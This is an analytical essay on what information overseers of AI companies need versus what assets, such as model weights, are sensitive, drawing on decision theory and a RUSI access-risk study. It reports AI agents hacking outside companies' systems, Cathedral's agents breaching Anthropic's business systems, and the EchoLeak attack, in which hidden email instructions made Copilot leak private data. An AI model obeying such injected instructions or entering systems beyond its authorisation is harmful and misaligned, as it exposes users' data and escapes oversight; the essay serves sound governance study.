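# What overseers of an AI company need to see: decision-relevant information and sensitive assets

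## Who oversees an AI company, and what it keeps secret

Overseeing an AI company means checking what it decides to do with its models and stopping it where necessary. Overseers need information to do this, but some of what they might want to examine is the company's most closely guarded property. For example, a director may have to vote on whether to release a new model. The company's testers have sent a summary of their results, which look acceptable, but the director would also like somebody independent to examine the model's internals, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The security team refuses because only a small group may see them.

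The security team may be refusing in good faith, to keep the model safe from theft. A thief who copies a model can run it anywhere, without the company's safeguards, and the company cannot take the copy back. The director also has a safety reason to look, so the problem is whether the director can vote responsibly without seeing what the security team is withholding.

### The overseers and their decisions

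An overseer is anyone whose job is to check or stop the company's decisions. The full board of directors has the broadest powers. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves strategy and can in principle block a release, but it learns most of what it knows from the executives it supervises. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after an employee revolt and pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety. The complaint still matters for oversight of any kind, because directors with the strongest power a board has did not think they could rely on what their chief executive told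 them.

Some boards hand safety questions to a smaller committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can halt a release that it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI made the committee independent, it said that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, acts less directly, by appointing and removing four of the seven directors. Its main decision, whom to put on the board, is a judgment about people more than about any particular model.

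Safety staff test models, judge their risks and advise on release. They see the evidence most directly but usually have the least authority over the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker). In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (summarised in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A director who heard only the executives' account of such testing might never learn that anyone had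 objected.

Internal auditors check whether the company follows its own rules, such as whether the required tests took place before a release or whether people who left a project lost their access to it. Outside assessors are independent organisations that test the company's models or review its claims about risk. An auditor decides whether a control worked, and an assessor decides what conclusion to sign and with what reservations. Neither normally decides whether a release goes ahead.

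### The White House Accord

Six companies have promised to put most of these overseers in place. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration was under pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

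The signed text, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of it. The September text had no deadlines. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed to the first ones on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them.

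| Layer | What each company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what their developers intend) during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Make sure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
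| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, receive their reports, and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The December statement names SpaceX in place of xAI, which the September accord had named. The pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it.

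Under the September text, the outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a check on the company's procedures, so a company could pass it by running every test it had promised and logging every alert, yet still release a dangerous model because it had chosen the wrong tests. The December statement describes a larger job, in which the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could do much of the narrower job from logs and interviews, but the larger one may require work on the model itself. Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". None of the four layers specifies what an auditor or a committee member may see.

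Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in formal standards for them, but the omissions are easy to confirm from the accord's text. Desai also wants the evaluator to have "access to sufficient evidence". Nearly everyone would agree to that, but there is dispute over how much evidence is sufficient and whether any of it has to come from the assets the company is trying to protect.

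### What the company is protecting

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training starts with roughly random values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The file is small relative to what it costs to produce. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

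A person who reads a model's weights learns almost nothing from the numbers. To learn anything from them, someone has to run the model and watch what it does, or use special software to study its activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output. When the director in the example asks to look at the internals, it would be more useful to ask for someone competent to do one of these things.

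Code is the software that trains the model, serves it to customers, tests it and monitors it for misuse. Engineers can inspect code by reading it, which they can't do with weights. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished ideas about how to build or train models, such as which data to use at which stage or how to reward a model for sound reasoning. Such an idea may be short enough to state in one sentence, so an employee can memorize it and leave the building without a physical search detecting it.

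Records are information about the models and the company's conduct, rather than the assets themselves. They include test results, the computing power used in a training run, release dates, incident logs and meeting minutes. Most records would be of little help to someone trying to build a rival model, so a company can usually show them to more people. But a record can contain an algorithmic secret, such as when an incident report describes the training method that caused a fault. Someone must then decide whether the director gets the whole report or a copy with that description blacked out.

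### Compartmentalization

Companies guard these assets partly with locks and encryption and partly by compartmentalization, which means limiting each secret to the people who need it for their work. A Financial Times report of July 2025 gave the name "information tenting" to OpenAI's version. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Employees could access only the projects they were specifically cleared for, according to a summary of the report by the technology site The Decoder. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. To keep weights from leaking over the internet, internal systems stayed offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. McKay's *Inside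 OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the policy also limited what staff could discuss in shared spaces and that fingerprint scanners controlled entry to the offices.

The tightening reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. DeepSeek was accused of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Tents are a poor defence against distillation, since a customer can collect a model's outputs without entering the office. They can protect whatever the outputs do not reveal, above all the weights and the training methods.

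Tents can also shut out overseers, because people are admitted only if they need the secret to do the project's work. This rule excludes directors, internal auditors and safety testers from other teams as well as spies, since none of them is building the model. Overseers then get in only by exception, and the manager who can grant the exception may be the one whose project they want to check.

An overseer outside the tent may also not know that a project exists, and nobody can ask for the test results of a model they have never heard of. Even insiders may each know only part of what matters. The engineer who changed the training method may not know what odd behaviour the testers saw, and the testers may not know that the method changed, so nobody has both facts, which would be alarming together. These are possible effects of tents, not an account of what happened at OpenAI. A company can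 avoid them by clearing a safety reviewer into every tent, but it then has to trust the reviewer with more secrets than almost anyone else on the staff.

### Three positions on what an overseer needs

One view is that the director needs only records. Directors of drug companies do not run the clinical trials. They read the results, ask who produced them and how, and look at what happened after earlier decisions. The weights would mean nothing to the director anyway. If the records are complete and true, the security team can keep its group small and the director can still vote well. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, came close to this view in one respect. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the rest of the world should judge AI developers "by externally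 verifiable behavior and results". That advice was for people outside the company, and it does not settle how much a committee member who can stop a release should ask to see.

The opposite view is that overseers need access to the assets themselves. Every record depends on someone's choices about what to test, what to write down and what to leave out of the summary, and that person usually works for the company. An overseer with access to the model and its code can investigate questions that nobody at the company thought of, or that somebody there preferred not to ask. But this access means making another copy of the weights or letting another person use them, and either increases the risk of theft.

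Another view is that overseers need answers that only someone with access to the assets can produce. The director never handles the weights. A trusted tester, perhaps an outside assessor working on the company's own machines, runs the test the director requests and reports the result. The director receives a document, as they would if existing records were enough, so the two views are easy to confuse. The difference is that here the director can have a new question tested on the model, by someone the project's managers did not pick, instead of relying on answers the company already has on file. Existing records are not enough if a sound vote depends on a fact that none of them contains. Even then, overseers don't need the assets themselves if a tester can find every such fact without anyone handing over a copy, and the overseers have good reason to believe the tester.

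## What makes information relevant to a decision

To judge whether records are enough, a director first has to know which facts the vote depends on. In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, information is relevant to a decision only if some possible finding would change the choice. If the director would vote to release the model whatever a safety test found, the test is irrelevant to the vote.

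The decision analyst Ronald Howard showed in 1966 how to put a price on this. He asked what a construction firm should pay a spy to learn the lowest rival bid for a government contract. The most it should pay is the profit it expects if it can set its own bid after hearing from the spy, minus the profit it expects if it must bid without knowing. This difference is the value of information. In symbols:

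V = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ U(a | e) − maxₐ U(a)

Here e is a possible finding, P(e) is its probability, a is an option, and U is the average payoff the decision-maker expects from that option, with or without the finding. In the first term, the decision-maker picks the best option for each finding, while in the second they must pick one option for all cases.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that V is never negative when the information is free. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s. Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge* that V is zero only if every finding would lead to the same act or the decision-maker is already certain what the finding will be.

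### A worked example

Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model is worth 10, releasing a dangerous one is worth −200, and holding the model back is worth 0. These payoffs are invented, and there is no industry standard to use instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved questions how AI developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently.

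Without any evidence, releasing the model has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the board doesn't release it. It would do so only if the chance of danger fell below 1 in 21 (about 4.8%), where the expected gain and loss are equal. The table shows how much different kinds of evidence are worth to this board.

| Evidence | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Expected payoff if the board releases after a pass | Value of the evidence |
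|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Ordinary test | 90% | 10% | 8.1 − 2 = 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Hands-on work | 90% | 1% | 8.1 − 0.2 = 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Weak test | 90% | 50% | 8.1 − 10 = −1.9 | 0, because the board should hold anyway |

The ordinary test correctly classifies 90% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. If a model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is 1.2%, so the board releases it; if it fails, the chance is 50%, so the board holds it back. The test is worth 6.1 because it lets the board release most of the safe models while stopping most of the dangerous ones.

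Now suppose an assessor with hands-on access to the model would catch 99% of dangerous models. The evidence is then worth 7.9, so the extra access adds 1.8. But access may also make theft more likely. If a theft would cause a loss of 1,000, the access is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.18 percentage points to the chance of theft. The board should accept an increase from 1% to 1.1%, for example, but refuse one from 1% to 1.3%. Even perfect information would add only 2.9 to what the ordinary test provides, so with these values no form of access could justify an increase of more than 0.29 points.

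The weak test catches only half of dangerous models. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 5.8%, which is still above the 4.8% at which the board would release, so the test is worth nothing to a board that knows how weak it is. A board that mistakes it for the ordinary test would do better with no test at all, because it releases after a pass, expecting to gain 6.1 when its true expectation is a loss of 1.9.

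This result doesn't contradict Good's proof, which assumes that the decision-maker knows how accurate the evidence is. But it means that facts about a test, such as how many dangerous models it has missed, can be as relevant to the vote as the test's result.

### Relevance depends on the overseer's options

The value of 6.1 depends on this board's options and beliefs, so the same test could be worth more or less to somebody else. *Entropy, Information, and Decision* illustrates this with a used car. How much you would pay to learn whether the car needs a valve job depends on whether you think you could buy it.

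A test's value can change with the board's options, even if the facts about the model stay the same. Suppose the board could also release the model to a few trusted customers, with a payoff of 4 if the model is safe and -10 if it is dangerous. Without evidence, this limited release has an expected payoff of 2.6, so the board would choose it over holding. With the ordinary test, the board would still release the model fully after a pass and hold it after a fail, for an expected payoff of 6.1. But the test now improves on a payoff of 2.6 instead of 0, so its value drops from 6.1 to 3.5.

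Overseers with different jobs therefore need different information about the same model. The full test results are highly relevant to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but much less relevant to a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who helps choose directors. The trustee might learn more from how the directors responded to an alarming result than from the result itself. Safety staff who can only advise need any information that could change their advice, but the advice is useful only if it could change what the chief executive or the board does.

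What an overseer needs to see therefore depends on which decision the overseer makes. A company can also make information irrelevant by taking away an overseer's power to act on it. For example, more access to test results won't help an overseer who has no power to stop anything.

### Summaries and the evidence behind them

Overseers usually see a report about the evidence, not the evidence itself. The statistician David Blackwell worked out what they can lose by this. Suppose that someone turns the evidence into a report by dropping details, merging categories or even introducing random errors. The report is a *garbling* of the evidence if its content depends only on the evidence and on chance:

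P(r | state) = Σₑ K(r | e) × P(e | state)

The state is the truth about the model, such as "safe" or "dangerous", and K(r | e) is the probability of report r given evidence e. The report can therefore contain no more information about the state than the evidence does.

Blackwell proved in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) that a garbling is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision or payoffs. He also proved the converse for problems with two states: if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, the second is a garbling of the first. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein extended the equivalence to more states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

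*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) explains why a garbled report can't be better than the full evidence. Anyone who has the full evidence can garble it in the same way and act as they would have on the report, so they can always do as well as someone who has only the report, and sometimes better.

For instance, suppose the ordinary test really has three results. Safe models come out clean 80% of the time, borderline 10% and failing 10%. Dangerous models come out clean 2% of the time, borderline 8% and failing 90%. The testers' summary counts borderline results as passes, so it reproduces the ordinary test and is worth 6.1. A board that saw all three results would release only after a clean one, because a borderline result leaves an 8.2% chance of danger. It would expect 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, which is 0.7 more than with the summary. If the summary had merged two grades of failure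 instead, the board would have lost nothing, since it would withhold the model after either.

An overseer may not need access to a sensitive asset such as a model, because a record may be just as good for the decision at hand. Blackwell's theorem implies that if every record is a noisy or incomplete version of what a competent person could learn from the model, an ideal overseer would never prefer the record. But the theorem compares sources across all possible decisions. A director voting on one decision may find that much of what the record leaves out is irrelevant to it.

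Blackwell noted that when there are only two states, the comparison depends on two error rates. Here, these are how often a test fails safe models and how often it passes dangerous ones. In the example, hands-on work does as well as the ordinary test on safe models and better on dangerous ones, so no board should prefer the ordinary test if the two cost the same. Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked this way for every board. A test that passed 95% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones would be worth only 4.55 to the board in the example, but a board that would lose 20 instead of 200 from a dangerous release would prefer that test to the ordinary one.

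### How a real board differs from the ideal one

Blackwell's theorem concerns an ideal decision-maker who understands all the evidence, which directors don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers explanations of why an AI model made a particular prediction. A program generates the explanation from the model's input and prediction, so by Blackwell's theorem the explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent who already has both. Real people might still do better with it, because they can't extract everything the input contains. Similarly, a director may vote better after reading a good tester's two-page report than after receiving ten thousand test transcripts. The tester may also add knowledge from earlier models, in which case the report is no longer a garbling of the transcripts.

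I would not want to lean too heavily on this, though.

Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, which found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. Similarly, a summary expected to help a director may not improve the director's decisions.

Reading also takes time, and a board that finds further inquiry burdensome may stop too soon. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives free advice from an AI system and then decides how much more effort to put into investigating. They measure the quality of the final choice and leave out the effort. If there are only two possible states, the advice never makes the choice worse on average, for a broad class of assumptions about how much effort investigating takes. With three states, the advice can make the choice worse on average,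 because it may leave the person confident enough to skip a useful investigation.

The same mathematics would apply to a summary from human testers. A real model can be safe, dangerous in a way the testers looked for, or dangerous in some other way. A summary that accurately reassures a busy board about the danger the testers looked for could lead the board to stop asking about other dangers.

Good's proof also assumes that observing a situation doesn't change it. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry until it is needed, lights it to make sure it is dry. Inspecting a model doesn't use it up, but it can raise the risk of theft. The board can account for this by subtracting the expected loss from theft, as in the example, if it can estimate how much the risk rises.

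The proof also requires decision-makers to know that they will respond sensibly to what they learn. A board that would give in to commercial pressure and release the model even after a failed test gains nothing by ordering the test. And few boards could honestly put the chance of danger at exactly 10%. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing rules for how they should decide. If a board can say only that the chance is between 2% and 20%, the value it calculates for a test is only a rough guide.

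### Three hard cases

Facts that are of little use separately can be relevant to a decision when combined. For example, an internal auditor may have to decide whether the company ran the required tests before it released a model. The auditor needs both the test date and the release date, even though the release date seems trivial by itself. This makes compartmentalization risky in a way that's easy to overlook, because managers who assess each fact separately may conclude that the overseer needs none of them.

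On Howard's definition, an incident log is relevant if a serious entry would lead the overseer to act, even if the log shows nothing unusual for months and no director changes a vote because of it. The overseer has to judge the log's value before reading it, by considering everything it might contain, so a quiet month doesn't show that checking was pointless. The blog Eight to Late (2012), summarising work by the organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March, instead describes information collected for surveillance as irrelevant to any decision except when something needs correcting. Even on Howard's definition, the training cost of a model that the company deleted years ago may be irrelevant now if no possible figure would prompt anyone to act. It could become relevant later, which is a reason to keep the record but not necessarily to show it to the board today.

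The definition works less well for a fact whose importance nobody yet knows. Suppose a training log shows a sudden jump in one of the model's scores, and the jump is an early sign of a danger no one has thought of. An overseer who has no idea what the jump might mean can't list the possible findings or work out which would change the vote. The log therefore looks worthless under the formula, even though reading it might prevent a disaster.

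### Discovering which decisions to make

This last case raises a serious objection to starting the definition from a known decision, because overseers need information partly to find out which questions to ask and which decisions they face. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) treat the framing of a decision as something the decision-maker has to understand and justify, alongside the system itself and the argument that it is safe. They also propose asking decision-makers which claims in the safety argument could be removed without changing the decision. This is close to Howard's test, but it only works on claims that somebody has already written down. The researchers have not yet tested how well their questions reveal what a decision-maker understands.

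In *The value of information and the value of awareness* (2013), the economist John Quiggin separates the value of becoming aware of a possible state from the value of learning which state is true. In the simplest case, there are two equally likely states, and the best possible payoff in either is, say, 2. Someone who has thought of only one state stakes everything on it and has an expected payoff of 1. Someone who knows about both can hedge, for a payoff of perhaps 1.8, and someone who also knows which state is true gets 2. Becoming aware of the second state is then worth 0.8, and learning which state is true adds 0.2. The two values always add up to 1 in this example, so the better the available hedge, the more of the gain comes from awareness.

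The release example has a hedge of this kind, since the board can always hold. Suppose the test catches only half of dangerous models because the other half are dangerous in a way nobody has thought to test for. A board unaware of this releases after a pass, and its true expected loss is 1.9. Learning that the second kind of danger exists would lead the board to hold, so that knowledge is worth 1.9 even without a new test of the model. But the board can't calculate this value beforehand because it gives the blind spot no probability, so it would value a search for blind spots at zero.

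The objection is therefore right that overseers should not have to justify every request by naming a finding that would change their vote. That rule gives too much weight to tests with unknown blind spots and too little to the searches that could expose them. This does not mean overseers should see everything. Almost any secret might turn out to matter, so if that possibility were enough to justify access, access would be unlimited.

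A board can do better by assigning a rough probability to the possibility that it has missed something. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the test catches only half of dangerous models, and otherwise trusts the 90% figure, finding out for certain is worth 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38. If a theft still means a loss of 1,000, the search should add no more than 0.038 percentage points to the chance of theft. The 20% is a guess that directors may dispute, but it gives them a reason to fund some open-ended investigation and a limit on the risk they should take for it.

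## What makes an asset dangerous to share

In the release example, hands-on access was worth its risk only if it added less than 0.18 percentage points to the chance of theft. That limit depended on an invented loss of 1,000. A real security team has to estimate both how much more likely a leak becomes and how much harm it would do. Sensitivity is the product of the two:

S = Δp × H

Δp is the increase in the chance of a leak when a particular person gets access in a particular way, and H is the harm the leak would do. The same model is therefore less sensitive when an assessor tests it on a guarded machine in the company's office than when the assessor takes a copy home. An ordinary document can be as sensitive as a model. If a careful inspection of the weights adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a leak whose harm is 1,000, the sensitivity (Δp × H) is 1. Emailing meeting notes to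 a hundred people might add 20 percentage points to the chance of a leak whose harm is 5, which also comes to 1.

The worry about losing weights in particular goes back largely to a report by RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them on the staff of leading AI companies. To reproduce a model from scratch, a rival needs training data, good methods and a lot of computing power. RAND quotes estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per 750 words. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

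Δp depends on how well the company already protects the asset. The RAND report lists 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report). *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts leading AI companies at about the third level, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not nation-states. Suppose thieves already have a chance p₀ of getting the weights, and an assessor's access gives them a separate route that works with probability q. Then

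Δp = q × (1 − p₀)

If q is 1% and p₀ is 10%, the access adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk of theft. If p₀ is 50%, it adds only 0.5. Poor security thus makes extra access look less risky, and the same access adds more risk once the company improves its defences. Even so, a company that could not keep out a foreign intelligence service should not attribute the whole risk of theft to the assessor.

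### Sensitivity and relevance

An asset's relevance depends on whether a finding from it could change the overseer's decision, while its sensitivity depends on what happens if it gets out. Neither can be inferred from the other, and there are real examples of all four combinations of high and low relevance and sensitivity. The New York Times reported the first example below. The rest come from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI.

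| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **Could change a decision to release a product** | The fact that OpenAI staff had given safety warnings, which executives reportedly dismissed | Working instructions for EchoLeak, an attack that made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, while the flaw was still open |
| **Would not change it** | Another copy of Meta's LLaMA weights, which reached the file-sharing network BitTorrent in 2023 | The login tokens that thieves took from the Drift chatbot in 2025 and used to steal companies' customer data |

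Another copy of the LLaMA weights does almost no harm, because anyone who wants that model can already get it. Model weights are therefore not always sensitive. The OpenAI warnings were embarrassing, but knowing they existed would not help anyone build or steal a model. If a manager refuses to show a director something like these warnings because it is "sensitive", the director should ask what a thief could do with it.

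Information that is more relevant to overseers is sometimes also more sensitive. For example, an assessor checking whether Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak would use the same details an attacker would have needed to exploit it.

### Copying, using and knowing

An overseer who "has access" to a model may have a copy of it, be able to use it, or only know facts about it. A copy is the hardest to control. Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023, but the full model, including its weights, became public and Meta could not withdraw it.

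People can use a model without having a copy of it, as chatbot customers do. RAND notes that most work with weights doesn't require unrestricted read access, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that resists copying. The file's size also makes it slower to steal over a network. Sending two terabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes nearly two days, which gives the security team time to notice, though a thief could avoid the slow connection by using a portable drive.

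Letting people use a model has its own risks, but the company can end their access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Such intruders can do harm while their access lasts, and they can keep whatever the model wrote for them. They lose the model itself when the company closes the account, unless they also copied the weights.

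Knowledge can't be taken back once it is shared. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough to be carried out "in the mind of an engineer", and that many more people need to know it than need to read the weights. An overseer who understands a one-sentence algorithmic secret has the asset, even if they read it in a guarded room or their password later expires. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

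Companies guard weights more closely than any other asset, yet an assessor can learn a lot about a model without holding its weights. An assessor can hardly examine an algorithmic secret properly, however, without learning the secret itself.

Someone who can only use a model, or who only knows how it was made, can also end up with a copy. In distillation, they train a rough copy on the model's outputs. Nicholas Carlini and others recovered part of a commercial language model itself through its ordinary interface, as Hurel and colleagues recount. More slowly, someone can learn enough about the data and methods to build a similar model. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software the company uses to train its AI. Hurel and colleagues could not tell from the published details whether anyone had used it to reproduce a model.

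### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Until recently, boards had little guidance on which kinds of access add which risks. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) complained in *Position Paper* that nobody understood the effects of different kinds of access well, which made it hard to govern access responsibly. The RUSI study tries to fill part of this gap. It draws on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and individual consultations with other specialists, involving 39 experts in all.

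They identify seven categories of security risk. Model theft means obtaining a working copy of the model, including by distillation, and capability reconstruction means learning enough to build something similar. Model manipulation is tampering with the model, while a safety bypass tricks an unchanged model into ignoring its safeguards. Accidental exposure can happen without an attacker. Credential compromise is the theft of an evaluator's login, and access persistence is access that continues after it should have ended. They also rate weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, though they treat it as a possible outcome of the other seven.

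The study's summary refers to six types of access, though the matrix itself has eight rows.

| What the evaluator can reach | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs, by sending it queries | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Internals, to read | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials | – |
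| Internals, to change | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials | – |
| Configuration, such as the standing instructions a model receives | – | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials | Safety bypass |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
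| Tools and outside connections | Persistence | Safety bypass | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and that queries and test results carry the least overall. Their "severity" ratings measure how much an attack depends on a given kind of access. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. Two kinds of access rated "high" can therefore involve very different amounts of harm. A company can use the matrix to think about Δp, but it still has to estimate H itself.

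For a board that relies on records, the most important finding is that access thought to be low-risk can enable worse attacks, because an intruder can use it to learn which defences exist and where to try next. Suppose a leaked test summary would cost the company 1 unit directly and raise the chance of a 1,000-unit theft by half a percentage point. Then H is 1 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 6, and a security team that counted only the direct cost would underestimate H by a factor of six.

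A security team could stretch this argument to cover any document by saying that an attacker might find it useful, so it is reasonable to make the team explain how an attacker could use it. For example, the team could justify restricting a list of a filter's weaknesses by explaining that an attacker could use the list to get past the filter.

The ratings also rest mainly on expert judgment. The study describes them as indicative and says that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and like any AI developer it has a stake in how much access outsiders get. The study covers outside evaluators and independent researchers, so a director who reads test results in a supervised room may add much less risk than the table suggests.

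### Records that help assessors and attackers

Some records are hard to classify because they are useful both to people checking a model and to people trying to copy or misuse it. One example is the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. It may show an assessor that the model gave a safe answer for a worrying reason, such as suspecting a test, but someone copying the model can also use it to train a new one on the reasoning steps as well as the answers. Hurel and colleagues put the chain of thought in a more restricted access level than final answers.

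However, an assessor needs far fewer transcripts than someone trying to copy the model. Distillation usually takes systematic, automated querying, while an assessor may learn a good deal from a few hundred well-chosen transcripts. The company can limit how many it shares and forbid the assessor to collect them for training, a contract term that Hurel and colleagues suggest. This seems better than offering only a summary, which might leave out the sentence about the test.

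Sharing material from weapons-related tests may endanger people who have nothing to do with the company. A board deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the model gave real help towards a weapon, how much, and how the testers can tell, but not the instructions it wrote. The company can give the board the conclusion and let a few qualified assessors read the transcripts. Even the conclusion is somewhat sensitive, because an attacker could use it to decide which model to steal.

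A single danger rating for "test results" is too coarse. Hurel and colleagues rate the contribution of test data to weaponisation as low, which may be right for a table of scores but is wrong for a transcript containing a workable recipe, since anyone who reads it gets the help that the safeguards were meant to withhold. A company that stores the scores and transcripts in one file will have to protect the scores as strictly as the recipe.

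Details of a safeguard's weakness usually become less dangerous to share once the weakness is fixed. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider sent an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it followed them and leaked private data to the attacker. Until the flaw was fixed, anyone who had the email's wording could try the same attack. Before a fix, a director deciding whether to keep the product running needs to know how often the attack works, what it exposes and when a fix will arrive, while the engineer checking the fix needs the email itself. Once the fix is in place, the company can show the director nearly everything, including how long the fix took, unless the same trick works on another product.

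Even compute figures can be dangerous to share. If a company's training runs suddenly use five times as much computing power, a rival can guess that a larger model is coming and begin to prepare. Combined with a hiring plan and a provisional release date, the figure may reveal most of the company's schedule. This information becomes much less sensitive once the model is released.

The harm from a leaked compute figure falls mainly on the company. A director has to care about losing a head start over competitors, because directors are also responsible for the business. An outside assessor concerned with public safety has less reason to accept that loss as grounds for secrecy. If the company includes commercial losses in H without separating them from danger to the public, it can make an ordinary business secret seem dangerous to the public. The director should ask for separate estimates of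 commercial harm and public harm.

### Protecting the records

A company can protect its model weights well and still have its business records exposed. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. The agents got in through third-party software, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) reports that they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, the company's internal chat.

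Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of information from its IT, sales and personnel systems. It said that the model weights, source code and users' conversations with Claude were safe, that its monitoring had spotted some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. But even on Anthropic's account, Cathedral got into the business systems without breaking the protection around the weights. Staff may discuss a failed safety test or an unfixed weakness in a meeting or on Slack, and a thief who finds that discussion can learn about the problem without the original test file.

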